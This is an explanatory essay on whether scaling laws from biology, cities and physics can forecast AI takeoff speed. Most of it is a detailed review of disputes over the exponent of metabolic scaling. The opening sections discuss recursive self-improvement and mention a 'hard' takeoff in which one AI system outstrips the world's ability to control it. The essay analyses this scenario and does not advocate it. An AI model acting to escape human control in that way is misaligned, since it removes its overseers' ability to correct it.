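# What Scaling Laws from Biology, Cities and Physics Can Tell Us About AI Takeoff Speed

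## The argument from scaling laws to the speed of AI progress

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, in calendar time. Estimates differ enormously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. For the higher level of ability, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, have in mind a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Some writers use "takeoff" to describe who gets ahead as well as how quickly. For example, in the "hard" takeoff that *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes, a single system outstrips the world's ability to control it.

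Some forecasters use scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a thing's size to its behavior, to predict how fast AI will progress. The energy use of animals, the economic output of cities and the error rates of AI models all follow such curves. These forecasters infer that AI progress should also follow a regular curve, and should slow down or stop for the same reasons that growth does elsewhere.

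### Recursive self-improvement

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, imagining an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Takeoff speed depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long each takes to build, but Good gave no figure for either. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later treated the explosion as a process of reinvestment, in which cognitive work produces more capacity for cognitive work, and the open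 problem is how fast that capacity grows.

Writers disagree about when the term applies. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the loop fizzles or explodes. By that definition, the loop is already running. The AI company Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without help. Its *When AI builds itself* places that stage in the future, though Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the probability of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of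 2028 at 60% or more.

None of these figures measures acceleration. A company can hand most of its coding to AI and still take as long to build each new model as it took to build the last, if the remaining work limits the speed of development. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the technical literature and describes systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. Wen found no study establishing that any system's self-improvement reliably accelerates.

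### Power laws, exponents and elasticities

A power law is a relation of the form y = c·x^α, where c is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. When x increases by 1%, y changes by about α%. If x is an animal's mass, y is its energy use and α is 3/4, then an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses 1,000 times as much energy (10,000^(3/4) = 1,000), or a tenth as much per gram. Exponents below 1, such as 3/4, are called sublinear, and exponents above 1 are called superlinear.

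Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into log y = log c + α·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope α. Researchers therefore plot such data on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. In the example, the line rises by three factors of ten for every four it moves to the right. These axes can also make large differences look small. On a chart that covers six factors of ten, an animal that uses twice the expected energy sits barely above the line.

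A power law of this kind relates two quantities but does not include time, so a forecaster who wants a speed must also know how quickly x grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. They base this on hardware that improves 1.5 times a year, investment that grows 2.5 times and algorithms that become three times as efficient. If some measure of ability rose as effective compute to the power 0.1, it would grow by about 26% a year. This growth would be far slower than that of effective compute, but it would still be exponential for as long as effective compute kept growing tenfold a year. A sublinear exponent alone therefore does not imply that progress will level off.

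A related idea from economics is elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), uses elasticities to model AI research. One of them measures how the pace of progress responds to research effort, accounting for duplicated work. If it were 0.5, doubling the effort would raise the pace by only 41%. An exponent fitted across many animals or cities looks similar, but it describes how two quantities vary together from case to case. Elephants use less energy per gram than mice, but a mouse fed until it doubled in weight would not necessarily follow the same curve. Interpreting a fitted exponent as an elasticity therefore requires a separate causal argument.

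### Diminishing returns, physical ceilings and universal exponents

Three different arguments travel under the name of scaling, and people often run them together.

The most common version of the argument starts from diminishing returns. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, opens with the example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the petri dish. Growth in a finite setting usually follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. The essay then lists five things that could flatten the curve for AI: compute, algorithms, training data, the slowness of experiments and the unpredictability of the world. Any one of these limits would be enough to slow growth, so anyone who predicts unbroken exponential growth has to rule out all five. Sorting algorithms are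 an example of diminishing returns. The large gain came between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, and later methods, such as Timsort in 2002, improved on it only slightly.

A 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones gives a more exact version of the argument. In the model, ideas get harder to find, so a constant number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential progress. As examples from AI, Tadepalli cites two improvements that developers can make only once: removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting a poor balance between model size and data. This is the strongest version of the argument because it includes a mechanism and doesn't rely on a list of things that stopped growing.

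The argument is weakest in its estimate of where the curve bends. The essay puts the bend near the ability of a very intelligent person who holds all human knowledge in their head, and concedes that a limit reached only after AI has used up the universe's resources would come too late to matter. One commenter accepted the S-curve but expected it to level off far above human level. AI systems have since produced proofs that had eluded people, which is evidence against the low estimate, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Mathematics needs no laboratory, though, so the essay's point about slow experiments still applies in biology or engineering.

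A variant of the argument uses AI's own scaling laws. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) observes that models' training error follows the established curves, with no break that would indicate self-improvement, and that human teams devised the main recent techniques. But a training curve relates error to resources for a given kind of algorithm, so it cannot show how fast people or AI systems will find better algorithms, as a commenter on the forum essay also pointed out.

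A separate argument, from physics, rests only on the premise that matter, energy and time are finite, rather than on any trend. Its best-known advocate is, surprisingly, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity". Ord quotes Kurzweil's doubt that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Any equation in which intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date must therefore fail before that date. This is hard to dispute, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. Kurzweil still expected rapid progress, with doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

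Physics also sets only the highest of several limits. Ord lists others that an intelligence explosion might reach sooner: the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the information in the available training data, or some flaw in the AI system that started the process. An explosion could stop at any of these, but it could also grow by many orders of magnitude first. We can't infer whether it would from the fact that infinite growth is physically impossible.

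The remaining argument is that scaling exponents are universal, so we can use measurements in one domain to learn about another. Its most influential version dates from 1997, when the physicist Geoffrey West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 exponent for metabolism from the geometry of the networks that carry blood and other fluids. West and others, including the physicist Luís Bettencourt, later looked for similar regularities in cities. The argument has a respectable precedent in physics, where very different materials share the same exponents close to the temperature at which they change phase. If an exponent follows from a few general features of a system, any system with those features should have the same exponent, whatever it is made of.

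To apply a biological scaling law to AI, a forecaster would have to identify what in AI research corresponds to body mass and to the branching network, and explain why the same constraint should apply. Genewein and colleagues draw on biology when they compare self-improvement in AI with genetic evolution, cultural evolution and the division of labour, but they borrow only mechanisms, not exponents. They list formulating "recursive improvement scaling laws" as future work because there is no historical precedent to fit a forecast to.

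Each of the three arguments can hold or fail independently of the others. Returns can diminish forever without reaching a ceiling, as with the square root of a number, which rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Growth can also reach a ceiling without slowing first, as when bacteria double at a steady rate until the dish is full. If universality held, it would favour slow or fast growth depending on which exponent applied to AI.

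### Superlinear scaling as a prediction of runaway growth

Similar reasoning has led other people to the opposite forecast. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 work Ord summarises, looked at about a million years of human history and found that population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people produced more ideas, which made it possible to support a larger population. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, but when the rate rises in proportion to size, the curve is a hyperbola, which is steeper and would reach infinity at a finite date.

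Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, applied the idea to machines in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI systems took over the work of improving computers, and ran on those computers, each doubling of speed would halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the total would never exceed four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the conclusion does not depend on exponential improvement in computing. A quadratic speed-up would be enough, though a linear one would not. More recently, Genewein and colleagues suggested that the abilities of a group of AI agents might rise superlinearly with its size and speed of collaboration.

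Solomonoff's sequence cannot run to its end because making a new generation of chips takes some minimum time. The larger difficulty is that the same analogy can easily support the opposite conclusion. Kremer uses human population as an example of runaway growth, while *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* uses it as an example of a flattening curve. Each description fits a different period. A forecaster in 1900 with excellent population data could not have predicted the later slowdown from the curve alone, and would have needed to know something about why families were having fewer children.

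### Height, speed and acceleration

A forecast of AI progress can concern how far progress can go, how fast it gets there, or whether it speeds up or slows down on the way. These can vary independently, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI can improve to 1,024 times the human level on some scale, which is ten doublings, and no further. It reaches that ceiling in twenty years if each doubling takes two years, and in ten months if each takes a month. On Solomonoff's schedule, it reaches the same ceiling in just under four years, with most of the improvement in the last year.

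The argument from physics concerns how high AI progress can go, while diminishing returns mainly affect whether it accelerates. Tadepalli models how diminishing returns weigh against whatever AI adds to research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up while the stock of computers and the number of human researchers stay fixed. This requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and also to do more of that research with each unit of compute. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Ideas get harder to find in all of them, so diminishing returns alone do not determine whether progress accelerates.

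Limits can also apply to the speed of AI progress without limiting the level of capability it reaches. Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop, in which an AI system helps to build its successor. If each cycle improved AI by a constant percentage, progress would speed up while the cycles were getting shorter, then become a very fast exponential, and only later level off at some ceiling. Forecasts of acceleration and of an S-curve would then both be right.

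Acceleration is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. But Ord points out that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Jack Clark predicts in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that AI progress will speed up, but this forecast has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen a unit.

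### Metabolism as a test case

Biologists don't have this problem with units, because they can weigh an animal and measure the oxygen it consumes, and they have done so for species from mice to elephants. Allometry, the study of how traits change with body size, goes back at least to Otto Snell's work in 1892. Kleiber's law, which dates from 1932, is the claim that resting metabolic rate rises with body mass to the power 3/4. Competing theories give different exponents. Simple geometry suggests 2/3, because a body that keeps its shape as it grows gains surface more slowly than volume and loses heat through its surface. The network theory of West, Brown and Enquist gives 3/4. If an exponent from one system ever applies to another, it should do so among animals, because they share ancestors, cells and chemistry.

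Exponents of 2/3 and 3/4 give increasingly different predictions as the range of extrapolation grows. A 70-kilogram person weighs 3,500 times as much as a 20-gram mouse. Extrapolating from the mouse with an exponent of 3/4 gives the person about 455 times the mouse's metabolic rate, while an exponent of 2/3 gives about 230 times. If recent trends held, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade, and over that range the two exponents would give predictions that differ almost sevenfold.

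## Disputes over fitting the metabolic scaling law

Every metabolic exponent is estimated from measurements of basal metabolic rate, the rate at which an animal uses energy while doing as little as possible. White and Kearney's *Determinants of inter-specific variation in basal metabolic rate* defines it for an adult bird or mammal that is resting, not reproducing and no longer digesting a meal. The measurement must also be made during the hours when the animal is normally inactive, and at a temperature at which it uses no extra energy to warm or cool itself. Biologists usually measure the animal's oxygen consumption, because each unit of oxygen releases almost the same amount of heat whatever food the body is burning. They have figures for more than 1,200 species but still disagree about whether the exponent is 2/3 or 3/4, or whether any single exponent fits.

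### From the surface law to Kleiber's law

Sarrus and Rameaux proposed the exponent of 2/3 in 1838, reasoning from heat loss through the body's surface. In 1883 the German physiologist Max Rubner supported it with measurements on seven dogs, which used about the same energy per square metre of skin whatever their size. This "surface law" became the accepted view. By 1901 a survey of many species had put the universal figure at about 50 watts per square metre, according to the physics review *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, by Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026).

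Max Kleiber, who studied farm animals, challenged the surface law in 1932. Physiologists had by then largely agreed on the conditions for measuring basal metabolic rate. Kleiber collected 13 measurements that met these conditions, from a dove to a steer, and found that an exponent of 0.74 fitted best. His data supported the challenge. When Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001) refitted the 13 points in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, they could firmly reject the surface law's exponent of 2/3 but not 3/4.

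Later the same year, Samuel Brody and his colleague Procter published a larger analysis, with more than 50 species. They found an exponent of 0.734 for mammals but 0.64 for birds, an early sign that one exponent might not fit all animals. Brody's 1945 compilation listed 67 mammals and gave 0.73. It became one of the most influential datasets in the field, but Dodds and colleagues noticed that 32 of the 67 points were artificial. Brody had calculated most of these from earlier formulas and adjusted a few for the animals' activity. The 35 real measurements give 0.72, so the artificial points barely changed the slope, but they made the evidence look stronger than it was because points calculated from a formula necessarily lie close to its line.

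Neither Kleiber nor Brody had measured exactly 3/4. Kleiber came to prefer 3/4 partly because it was easy to calculate on a slide rule with two square roots, while 0.734 requires a table of logarithms. In a 1961 book Kleiber wrote that there was "not much point in discussing" which of the two exponents fitted better. This was reasonable for farm work, because their predictions differ by about 14% over the range of Kleiber's own animals, from 150 grams to 679 kilograms.

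Rounding does more harm when people apply the result to all living things. In 1960 the physiologist Axel Hemmingsen extended the rule to cold-blooded animals and single-celled organisms. Hemmingsen had 15 points for mammals, mostly Brody's, and instead of fitting a line to them drew one with a slope of 0.73, because Kleiber and Brody had established that value. John Prothero later showed that the slope for single-celled organisms could be anything from about 0.60 to 0.75, depending on which ones the analysis included. Despite these doubts, Smil (2000), in the *Nature* essay *Laying down the law*, still presented Kleiber's law as something every living thing obeys, from microbes to whales. The physicists and biologists who set out in the 1990s to derive exactly 3/4 from theory were therefore explaining a number chosen partly because it was easy to use on a slide rule.

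### The reanalyses of 2001 to 2004

Dodds and colleagues reopened the question by treating an exponent of 2/3 as the null hypothesis. They tested it against data on 391 mammals, published by the physiologist Alfred Heusner in 1991, and on 398 birds. White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass(2/3)*, compiled data on 619 mammals from 19 orders, adjusted for several biological complications, and also favoured 2/3.

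A year later, Savage, Gillooly and colleagues (2004) defended the 3/4 exponent in *The predominance of quarter-power scaling in biology*. Their group included West, Brown and Enquist, whose network theory predicts 3/4. They merged the existing data collections into one of 626 species and found values for the same species, taken from the same original study, that differed by a factor of ten. Some of these differences came from copying errors or misplaced decimal points.

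| Analysis | Data | Exponent | 95% interval | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodds and colleagues | 391 mammals | 0.710 | 0.689–0.731 | neither |
| Dodds and colleagues | the 357 mammals up to 10 kg | 0.668 | 0.643–0.693 | 2/3 |
| Dodds and colleagues | 398 birds | 0.664 | 0.650–0.678 | 2/3 |
| White and Seymour | 469 mammals, after exclusions and a temperature correction | 0.675 | 0.662–0.688 | 2/3 |
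| Savage and colleagues | 626 mammals | 0.712 | 0.699–0.724 | neither |
| Savage and colleagues | the same mammals, averaged in 52 size classes | 0.737 | 0.711–0.762 | 3/4 |

The 95% interval is the range of exponents that the data do not rule out by the usual statistical standard, assuming a power law is the right kind of curve. When the two camps fit a line to all their mammals, they get almost the same exponent, 0.710 and 0.712, which is between 2/3 and 3/4. Their estimates diverge only once they restrict, correct or reweight the data. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, similarly found that controversies over such laws in the study of earthquakes, word frequencies, cities and metabolism persist mainly because researchers use different methods, models and interpretations, with new observations playing a smaller part.

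Altmann also points out that a large enough dataset will make any departure from a law statistically significant. The margin of error with 13 animals is wide enough to include a simple fraction, but with 626 it probably isn't, even if the fraction is still good enough for many practical purposes.

Even analyses of the same data can reach different conclusions. Dodds and colleagues rejected a slope of 2/3 for the full set of 391 mammals using a standard test of the slope. They could not reject it using a second test, which checks whether species' deviations from a 2/3 line tend to rise or fall with body mass. The second test uses only the rank order of the masses, so an elephant counts as one place above the next heaviest species, however much heavier it is. Heusner's own analysis of the same 391 species, in *Size and Power in Mammals* (1991), gave a slope of 0.678. It used methods that reduce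 the influence of outlying species and allow groups of animals to have the same slope but different intercepts.

### Choices that move the exponent

The exponents 2/3 and 3/4 differ by only 0.083. Several defensible choices in the analysis each shift the estimated exponent by a quarter to a half of that difference, so two or three shifts in the same direction can move the estimate from one value to the other.

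**Logarithms or raw values.** Nearly all these studies fit a straight line to logarithms, so a species 40% above the line counts the same whether it is a mouse or an elephant. A fit to the raw values measures errors in watts. A mouse uses about 0.2 watts at rest and an elephant a couple of thousand, so a 1% error for the elephant outweighs the mouse's entire metabolism, and the few heaviest species determine the curve. Critics of logarithms say the fitted line can mislead when converted back into watts, because it then describes a typical animal of each size rather than the average one. The choice should depend on how the data scatter. Dodds and colleagues found that proportional deviations from the line roughly follow a bell curve, which favours logarithms.

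The fitted slope depends on the type of regression. Ordinary regression assumes that all the error is in the metabolic rate and none in the mass. Reduced major axis regression allows for error in both, and always gives a steeper line because its slope is the ordinary slope divided by the correlation between the two variables. For mammals that correlation is about 0.97, so a slope of 0.69 becomes 0.71. Savage and colleagues used ordinary regression for mammals because it is much easier to weigh an animal accurately than to measure its metabolism. They used reduced major axis regression for plants, whose mass they had estimated from stem thickness.

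**Averaging within size classes.** Of the 626 mammal species, 477 weigh less than a kilogram. To stop these small species from dominating the fit, Savage and colleagues grouped the species into size classes, each spanning a 26% increase in mass, and averaged the species within each class. A class with one large species then counts as much as a class with dozens of mice and voles. This raised the exponent from 0.712 to 0.737 and brought 3/4 back inside the confidence interval.

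There is a good case for averaging, since the available species are the ones physiologists happened to study rather than a balanced sample. But if one straight line described all mammals, the slope would be the same for large and small species, and giving the large ones more weight should hardly change it. The slope did shift, which suggests that the relationship is curved.

**Body temperature.** Larger mammals are slightly warmer, by about 0.2°C for each tenfold increase in mass, and chemical reactions run faster in a warmer body. White and Seymour therefore adjusted the metabolic rates of all species to the same temperature, which lowers the exponent. Savage and colleagues calculated that the adjustment lowers it by only 0.02, too little to settle the dispute by itself.

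**Shared ancestry.** Standard statistical methods treat species as independent, but 179 of Heusner's 391 mammals were rodents, which inherited much of their physiology from common ancestors. White and Seymour dealt with this by also averaging species into genera, families and orders. Savage and colleagues objected that averaging by order left only 17 data points, which covered a much narrower range of masses. Newer methods keep every species and use the family tree to estimate how strongly close relatives' deviations from the fitted line should be correlated.

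Combining groups can also create a misleading slope. In an older set of bird data, perching birds gave an exponent of 0.724 and all other birds 0.723, but the combined data gave 0.668. Perching birds tend to be smaller and use more energy for their size, so they raise the lower end of the combined line and flatten it. The review *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* (2020) lists several later analyses that rejected both fractions for mammals, including *Phylogeny and metabolic scaling in mammals*, by Capellini, Venditti and Barton. The review calls the search for a unifying explanation futile.

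**What counts as resting**

Cattle, sheep and other ruminants rely on microbes to break down their food, which stays in the gut for days. A ruminant may need a week without food before it stops digesting, and may never stop completely, yet researchers have typically fasted large plant-eaters for three days or less. Digestion raises the metabolic rate, by a larger factor in larger animals, so these measurements raise the large-animal end of the fitted line. Large herbivores make up about 5% of mammal species but account for four of Kleiber's 13 data points.

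White and Seymour left out such animals, along with kangaroos, rabbits and shrews, for which basal conditions are also doubtful. A shrew, for instance, may be unable to fast and rest at the same time. Exclusions of this kind lower the exponent from about 0.71 to 0.69. Savage and colleagues replied that White and Seymour had discarded most of the smallest and largest mammals, reducing the range of masses from 5.5 orders of magnitude to 4.5. The measurements on cattle are probably too high, but without large animals it is hard to tell the two exponents apart.

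Savage and colleagues also questioned whether basal rate is the right quantity, since natural selection acts on animals that move and eat. They found exponents of 0.749 for the average energy use of mammals in the wild and 0.828 for the maximum during exercise. If the exponent depends on what the animal is doing, some of the disagreement over its value comes from studies that measured different things. Any active or digesting animals in a basal dataset would also probably raise its exponent.

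### A curve instead of a straight line

The data had long suggested a curve rather than the straight line that all of these fits assumed. Dodds and colleagues split Kleiber's 13 points at 10 kilograms and found a slope of 0.667 for the five lighter animals and 0.754 for the eight heavier ones. In Heusner's collection, the slope was 0.668 below 10 kilograms and 0.877 above it, although only 34 species were that heavy. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, reported that the slope rose with mass in both the 391-species and the 619-species collections.

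Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues (2010), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*, made the strongest case. Their authors included Van Savage, who had led the defence of 3/4 six years earlier. They used 636 species from a carefully screened collection and added one term to the usual equation:

log B = β₀ + β₁·log M + β₂·(log M)²

Here B is the basal metabolic rate in watts, M is the mass in grams, and the logarithms are to base 10. If β₂ is zero, the equation is an ordinary power law with exponent β₁. Otherwise the line curves on a log-log plot, and its slope at any mass is β₁ + 2β₂·log M. The fit gave β₁ = 0.540 and β₂ = 0.0322. If the data came from a true power law, the chance of curvature this strong would be about one in a billion.

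With these values, the slope passes 2/3 at about 93 grams and 3/4 at about 1.8 kilograms. In a smaller set of 447 species, for which the group could also correct for body temperature, the slope rises from 0.57 to 0.87 across the full range of masses. Each side in the old dispute had therefore described part of the curve. A straight line fitted to curved data has roughly the slope of the curve at the middle of the sample, so datasets with more large mammals produce higher exponents. Kolokotrones and colleagues used this to predict the exponents of eight earlier datasets from only the distribution of masses in each.

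The curvature also remained after correcting for ancestry, diet, habitat and climate, and appeared in two other compilations. The group had left the orca and the Asian elephant out of the fit, and the curve predicted both well. These predictions are better evidence than the tiny probability, because a curve with an extra term always fits its own data at least as well as a straight line does, but it may not predict animals left out of the fit.

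By the most common measure of fit, the curve is only slightly better than the straight line, accounting for 96.1% of the variation in metabolic rate compared with 95.8%. Mammals differ so much in size that almost any steadily rising line will account for most of the variation. A fit of 96% is therefore weak evidence that the exponent is right, or that there is a constant exponent at all.

The physicist Niall MacKay objected to the quadratic equation, in an argument we know from a reply by three of the original authors, *Curvature in metabolic scaling: A reply to MacKay* (Deeds, Savage and Fontana, 2011). MacKay saw no physical reason for metabolism to follow a quadratic in logarithms. A power law has the same form at every size, whereas the quadratic curve is flat at one particular mass. With the published values, that mass is about four billionths of a gram, and below it the equation implies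 that metabolic rate falls as mass rises. MacKay proposed fitting the straight line first and then looking for curvature in the residuals.

Deeds and colleagues replied that they had used the quadratic to detect a bend, not to explain it, and that β₂, the only number needed to detect it, is the same in any units. They added that MacKay's two-step method is bound to fit worse than estimating all the parameters at once. These arguments are convincing on whether the bend exists. But a formula that only describes the data gives no reason to expect the bend to continue where there are no data, so MacKay's complaint about missing physics is a serious objection to extrapolating it.

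### Extrapolating beyond the measured animals

If one animal is a hundred times heavier than another, an exponent of 3/4 predicts that it will use 31.6 times as much energy (100^(3/4)), and an exponent of 2/3 predicts 21.5 times. These predictions differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is easy to miss because small mammal species commonly fall a factor of 1.4 above or below the fitted line. For a millionfold difference in mass, the predictions are about 31,600 times and 10,000 times the energy, which differ by more than a factor of three.

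With the curve, the predicted increase in metabolic rate also depends on the starting mass. The published equation, without the temperature correction, gives a 24-fold increase from a 20-gram mouse to a 2-kilogram animal and a 43-fold increase from 2 to 200 kilograms, though mass rises a hundredfold in both cases. Extended to a 20-tonne animal, a million times the mass of the mouse, the equation gives a metabolic rate about 80,000 times the mouse's, far above either power law.

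Nobody has checked these figures on a 20-tonne animal. The largest animal in the modern datasets with a directly measured basal rate is an orca of about five tonnes. Its trainers spent several months teaching it to rest under a hood over its blowhole for up to half an hour at a time. Ilker and colleagues also plot larger whales, including the blue whale, but note that those values are extrapolated from smaller species. Extrapolated points cannot confirm that a scaling law holds for the largest animals, for the same reason that Brody's calculated points could not confirm the exponent.

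Kolokotrones and colleagues found that the slope of their fitted curve would reach 1 at about 100 tonnes, roughly the mass of a blue whale. Beyond that point, each 1% increase in mass would require more than a 1% increase in energy, which they suggested might limit how large an animal can grow. They also warned that the apparent trend might be an artifact of having little data on large animals. The estimated limit also depends heavily on which of two equations is used, even though they have very similar coefficients and both fit the measured animals well. The temperature-corrected equation puts the critical mass nearer 75 tonnes, while the equation without the correction, fitted to more species, puts it at about 14 tonnes, far below the mass of a blue whale.

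A takeoff forecast is an extrapolation of this kind because it concerns AI systems far more capable than any that exist. Researchers have had to refit AI scaling laws too, so a forecaster can't assume that a published exponent is settled. The margin of error around an exponent also doesn't cover the main risk. For the 626 mammals, the 95% interval of 0.699 to 0.724 means that metabolic rate rises by a factor of between 16,000 and 22,000 when mass increases a millionfold. The three curves that biologists have seriously defended give factors from 10,000 to 80,000. The interval is much narrower because it allows for error in the slope of a straight line, but not for the possibility that the line bends.

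## How much the exponent varies among organisms

Most of the species in these disputes are mammals, which make up a small part of life. Biologists have also measured bacteria, insects, fish, trees and whole ant colonies. The exponents range from below 2/3 to above 1, a much wider spread than the gap between 2/3 and 3/4. In some groups, therefore, larger organisms use at least as much energy per gram as smaller ones.

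### From bacteria to whales

In 2010 DeLong, Okie and colleagues compared prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus), protists (single cells with a nucleus) and small aquatic animals. They used 167 species that were active and fed and 188 that were inactive or starved, with masses spanning about 16 orders of magnitude. The exponent was 1.7 to 2.0 for prokaryotes, 1.0 to 1.1 for protists and 0.76 to 0.79 for the animals, so only the animals came near Kleiber's law. Okie (2011) includes the study in the dissertation *Allometric scaling and metabolic ecology of microorganisms and major evolutionary transitions*.

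The same study found that among prokaryotes, populations of larger species can grow faster, while among protists and animals they grow more slowly. Prokaryotes also turned each joule of energy into about 14 times as much new biomass as the small animals did.

The steep slope for prokaryotes is the least secure of these results. DeLong and colleagues used reduced major axis regression, which raises a slope most when the points scatter widely. In *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology*, Clarke (2025) gives exponents of 1.28 for 165 prokaryotes and 1.00 for 103 protists, and treats metabolism in both as roughly proportional to mass. In the data that Ilker and colleagues plot, the exponent for prokaryotes is only 1.11, and size accounts for 3% of the variation in their energy use per gram, compared with 79% in mammals. The basal rate is also hard to define for prokaryotes. Johnson (2009)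 notes that biologists rarely apply the idea to single cells, which spend most of their available energy on growth.

In *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (2023), Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues plotted 2,912 species whose masses span about 22 orders of magnitude. A single line fitted to all of them has an exponent of 0.95, although the exponents they cite for insects, birds, mammals and fish range from 0.66 to 0.86. If an exponent of 3/4 held over the whole range, the largest organisms would use about 300,000 times less energy per gram than the smallest. But Ilker and colleagues, using the same data, found that energy use per gram is within a factor of ten of the average for 86% of the organisms. Makarieva, Gorshkov and colleagues had reported a similar pattern for 3,006 species in *Mean mass-specific metabolic rates are strikingly similar across life's major domains*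 (2008).

### Differences among animals and plants

Clarke's review gives exponents for many groups of animals. For vertebrates at rest, Clarke fitted one point per species and allowed for body temperature. Clarke fitted field rates, which measure the energy animals use in a normal day in the wild, without a temperature term. The invertebrate exponents come from various published studies.

| Group | Exponent at rest | Species | Exponent in the field | Species |
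|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals above 150 g | 0.75 | 279 | 0.82 | 76 |
| Reptiles | 0.76 | 155 | 0.89 | 55 |
| Fish | 0.83 | 69 | – | – |
| Birds | 0.64 | 83 | 0.66 | 147 |
| Insects | 0.82 | 391 | – | – |
| Bivalve molluscs | 0.76 | 77 | – | – |
| Crabs, shrimps and relatives | 0.69 | 35 | – | – |
| Bristle worms | 0.61 | 17 | – | – |
| Jellyfish, corals and relatives | 0.92 | 13 | – | – |
| Comb jellies | 0.97 | 8 | – | – |

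Clarke sees a pattern in these figures. Animals with some kind of circulatory system mostly have exponents between 0.6 and 0.8, while jellyfish, comb jellies and sponges, which have no circulatory system, have exponents close to 1. Flatworms are an exception. They also lack a circulatory system, but the two species studied have exponents of 0.72 and 0.75.

The exponent still varies within smaller groups. For insects, Clarke's exponent is 0.82 and Hoehler and colleagues cite 0.66, but Schönberger, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Macroevolution of Steep Interspecific Metabolic Allometry in an Old Insect Order*, found a slope close to 1 for dragonflies and damselflies. Cell size, nucleus size and body surface area did not explain the steep slope. For birds, *Genome and life-history evolution link bird diversification to the end-Cretaceous mass extinction* (2024) estimated slopes from 0.65 to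 0.84, using a model that lets the slope change between branches of the family tree. Pequeno and Glazier (2025), in *Divergent evolution of colony‐level metabolic scaling in ants*, compared colonies of 51 ant species and found that a colony's energy use rises more steeply with its mass in species that eat more animal prey.

In plants, the exponent depends on size. In 2010 Shigeta Mori and colleagues measured the respiration of 271 whole plants, roots included, and found that the exponent fell from about 1 in the smallest seedlings to about 3/4 in large saplings and trees. Most researchers can't enclose a whole tree, so they usually measure seedlings, saplings or separate parts such as leaves. Applying an exponent from seedlings alone to a forest tree would overstate how much energy the tree uses.

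### The average and the spread

In *Why are metabolic scaling exponents so controversial?*, Isaac and Carbone (2010) argued that one camp had focused on the average exponent and the other on the variation around it. They estimated both from data on 1,242 animal species, using a mixed-effects model, which fits an overall slope and lets each group's slope differ from it. The estimated average was 3/4, but half of all orders (the taxonomic rank of rodents and of beetles) had exponents outside the range 0.68 to 0.82.

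This spread matters more than the average for predicting a new case. If the orders follow a bell curve, about 95% of them have exponents between 0.55 and 0.95. A hundredfold increase in mass would then multiply energy use by anywhere from 13 to 79. Measuring more species would give a more precise average but would not narrow this range, because the orders really do differ.

*Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law* (Glazier, 2022) is the largest survey of the variation. It counts 358 studies from 1900 to 2019 that reported significant variation in the exponent and 22 that supported a single value of 3/4. The count exaggerates the imbalance, because a study of one species can report variation but can hardly establish a universal law. Reported exponents range from about 0.1 to 1.6, though most are between 0.5 and 1.

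Stronger evidence in the survey comes from 642 fitted relationships from 218 animal species. About half had exponents that differed significantly from 3/4. Of the relationships that covered at least two and a half orders of magnitude in mass, 88.5% had exponents that differed significantly from 3/4. As the range of masses widened, the exponents converged only on the broad band between 0.5 and 1. They should have converged on 3/4 if, as defenders of that value had argued, the variation came from small samples with narrow ranges of mass.

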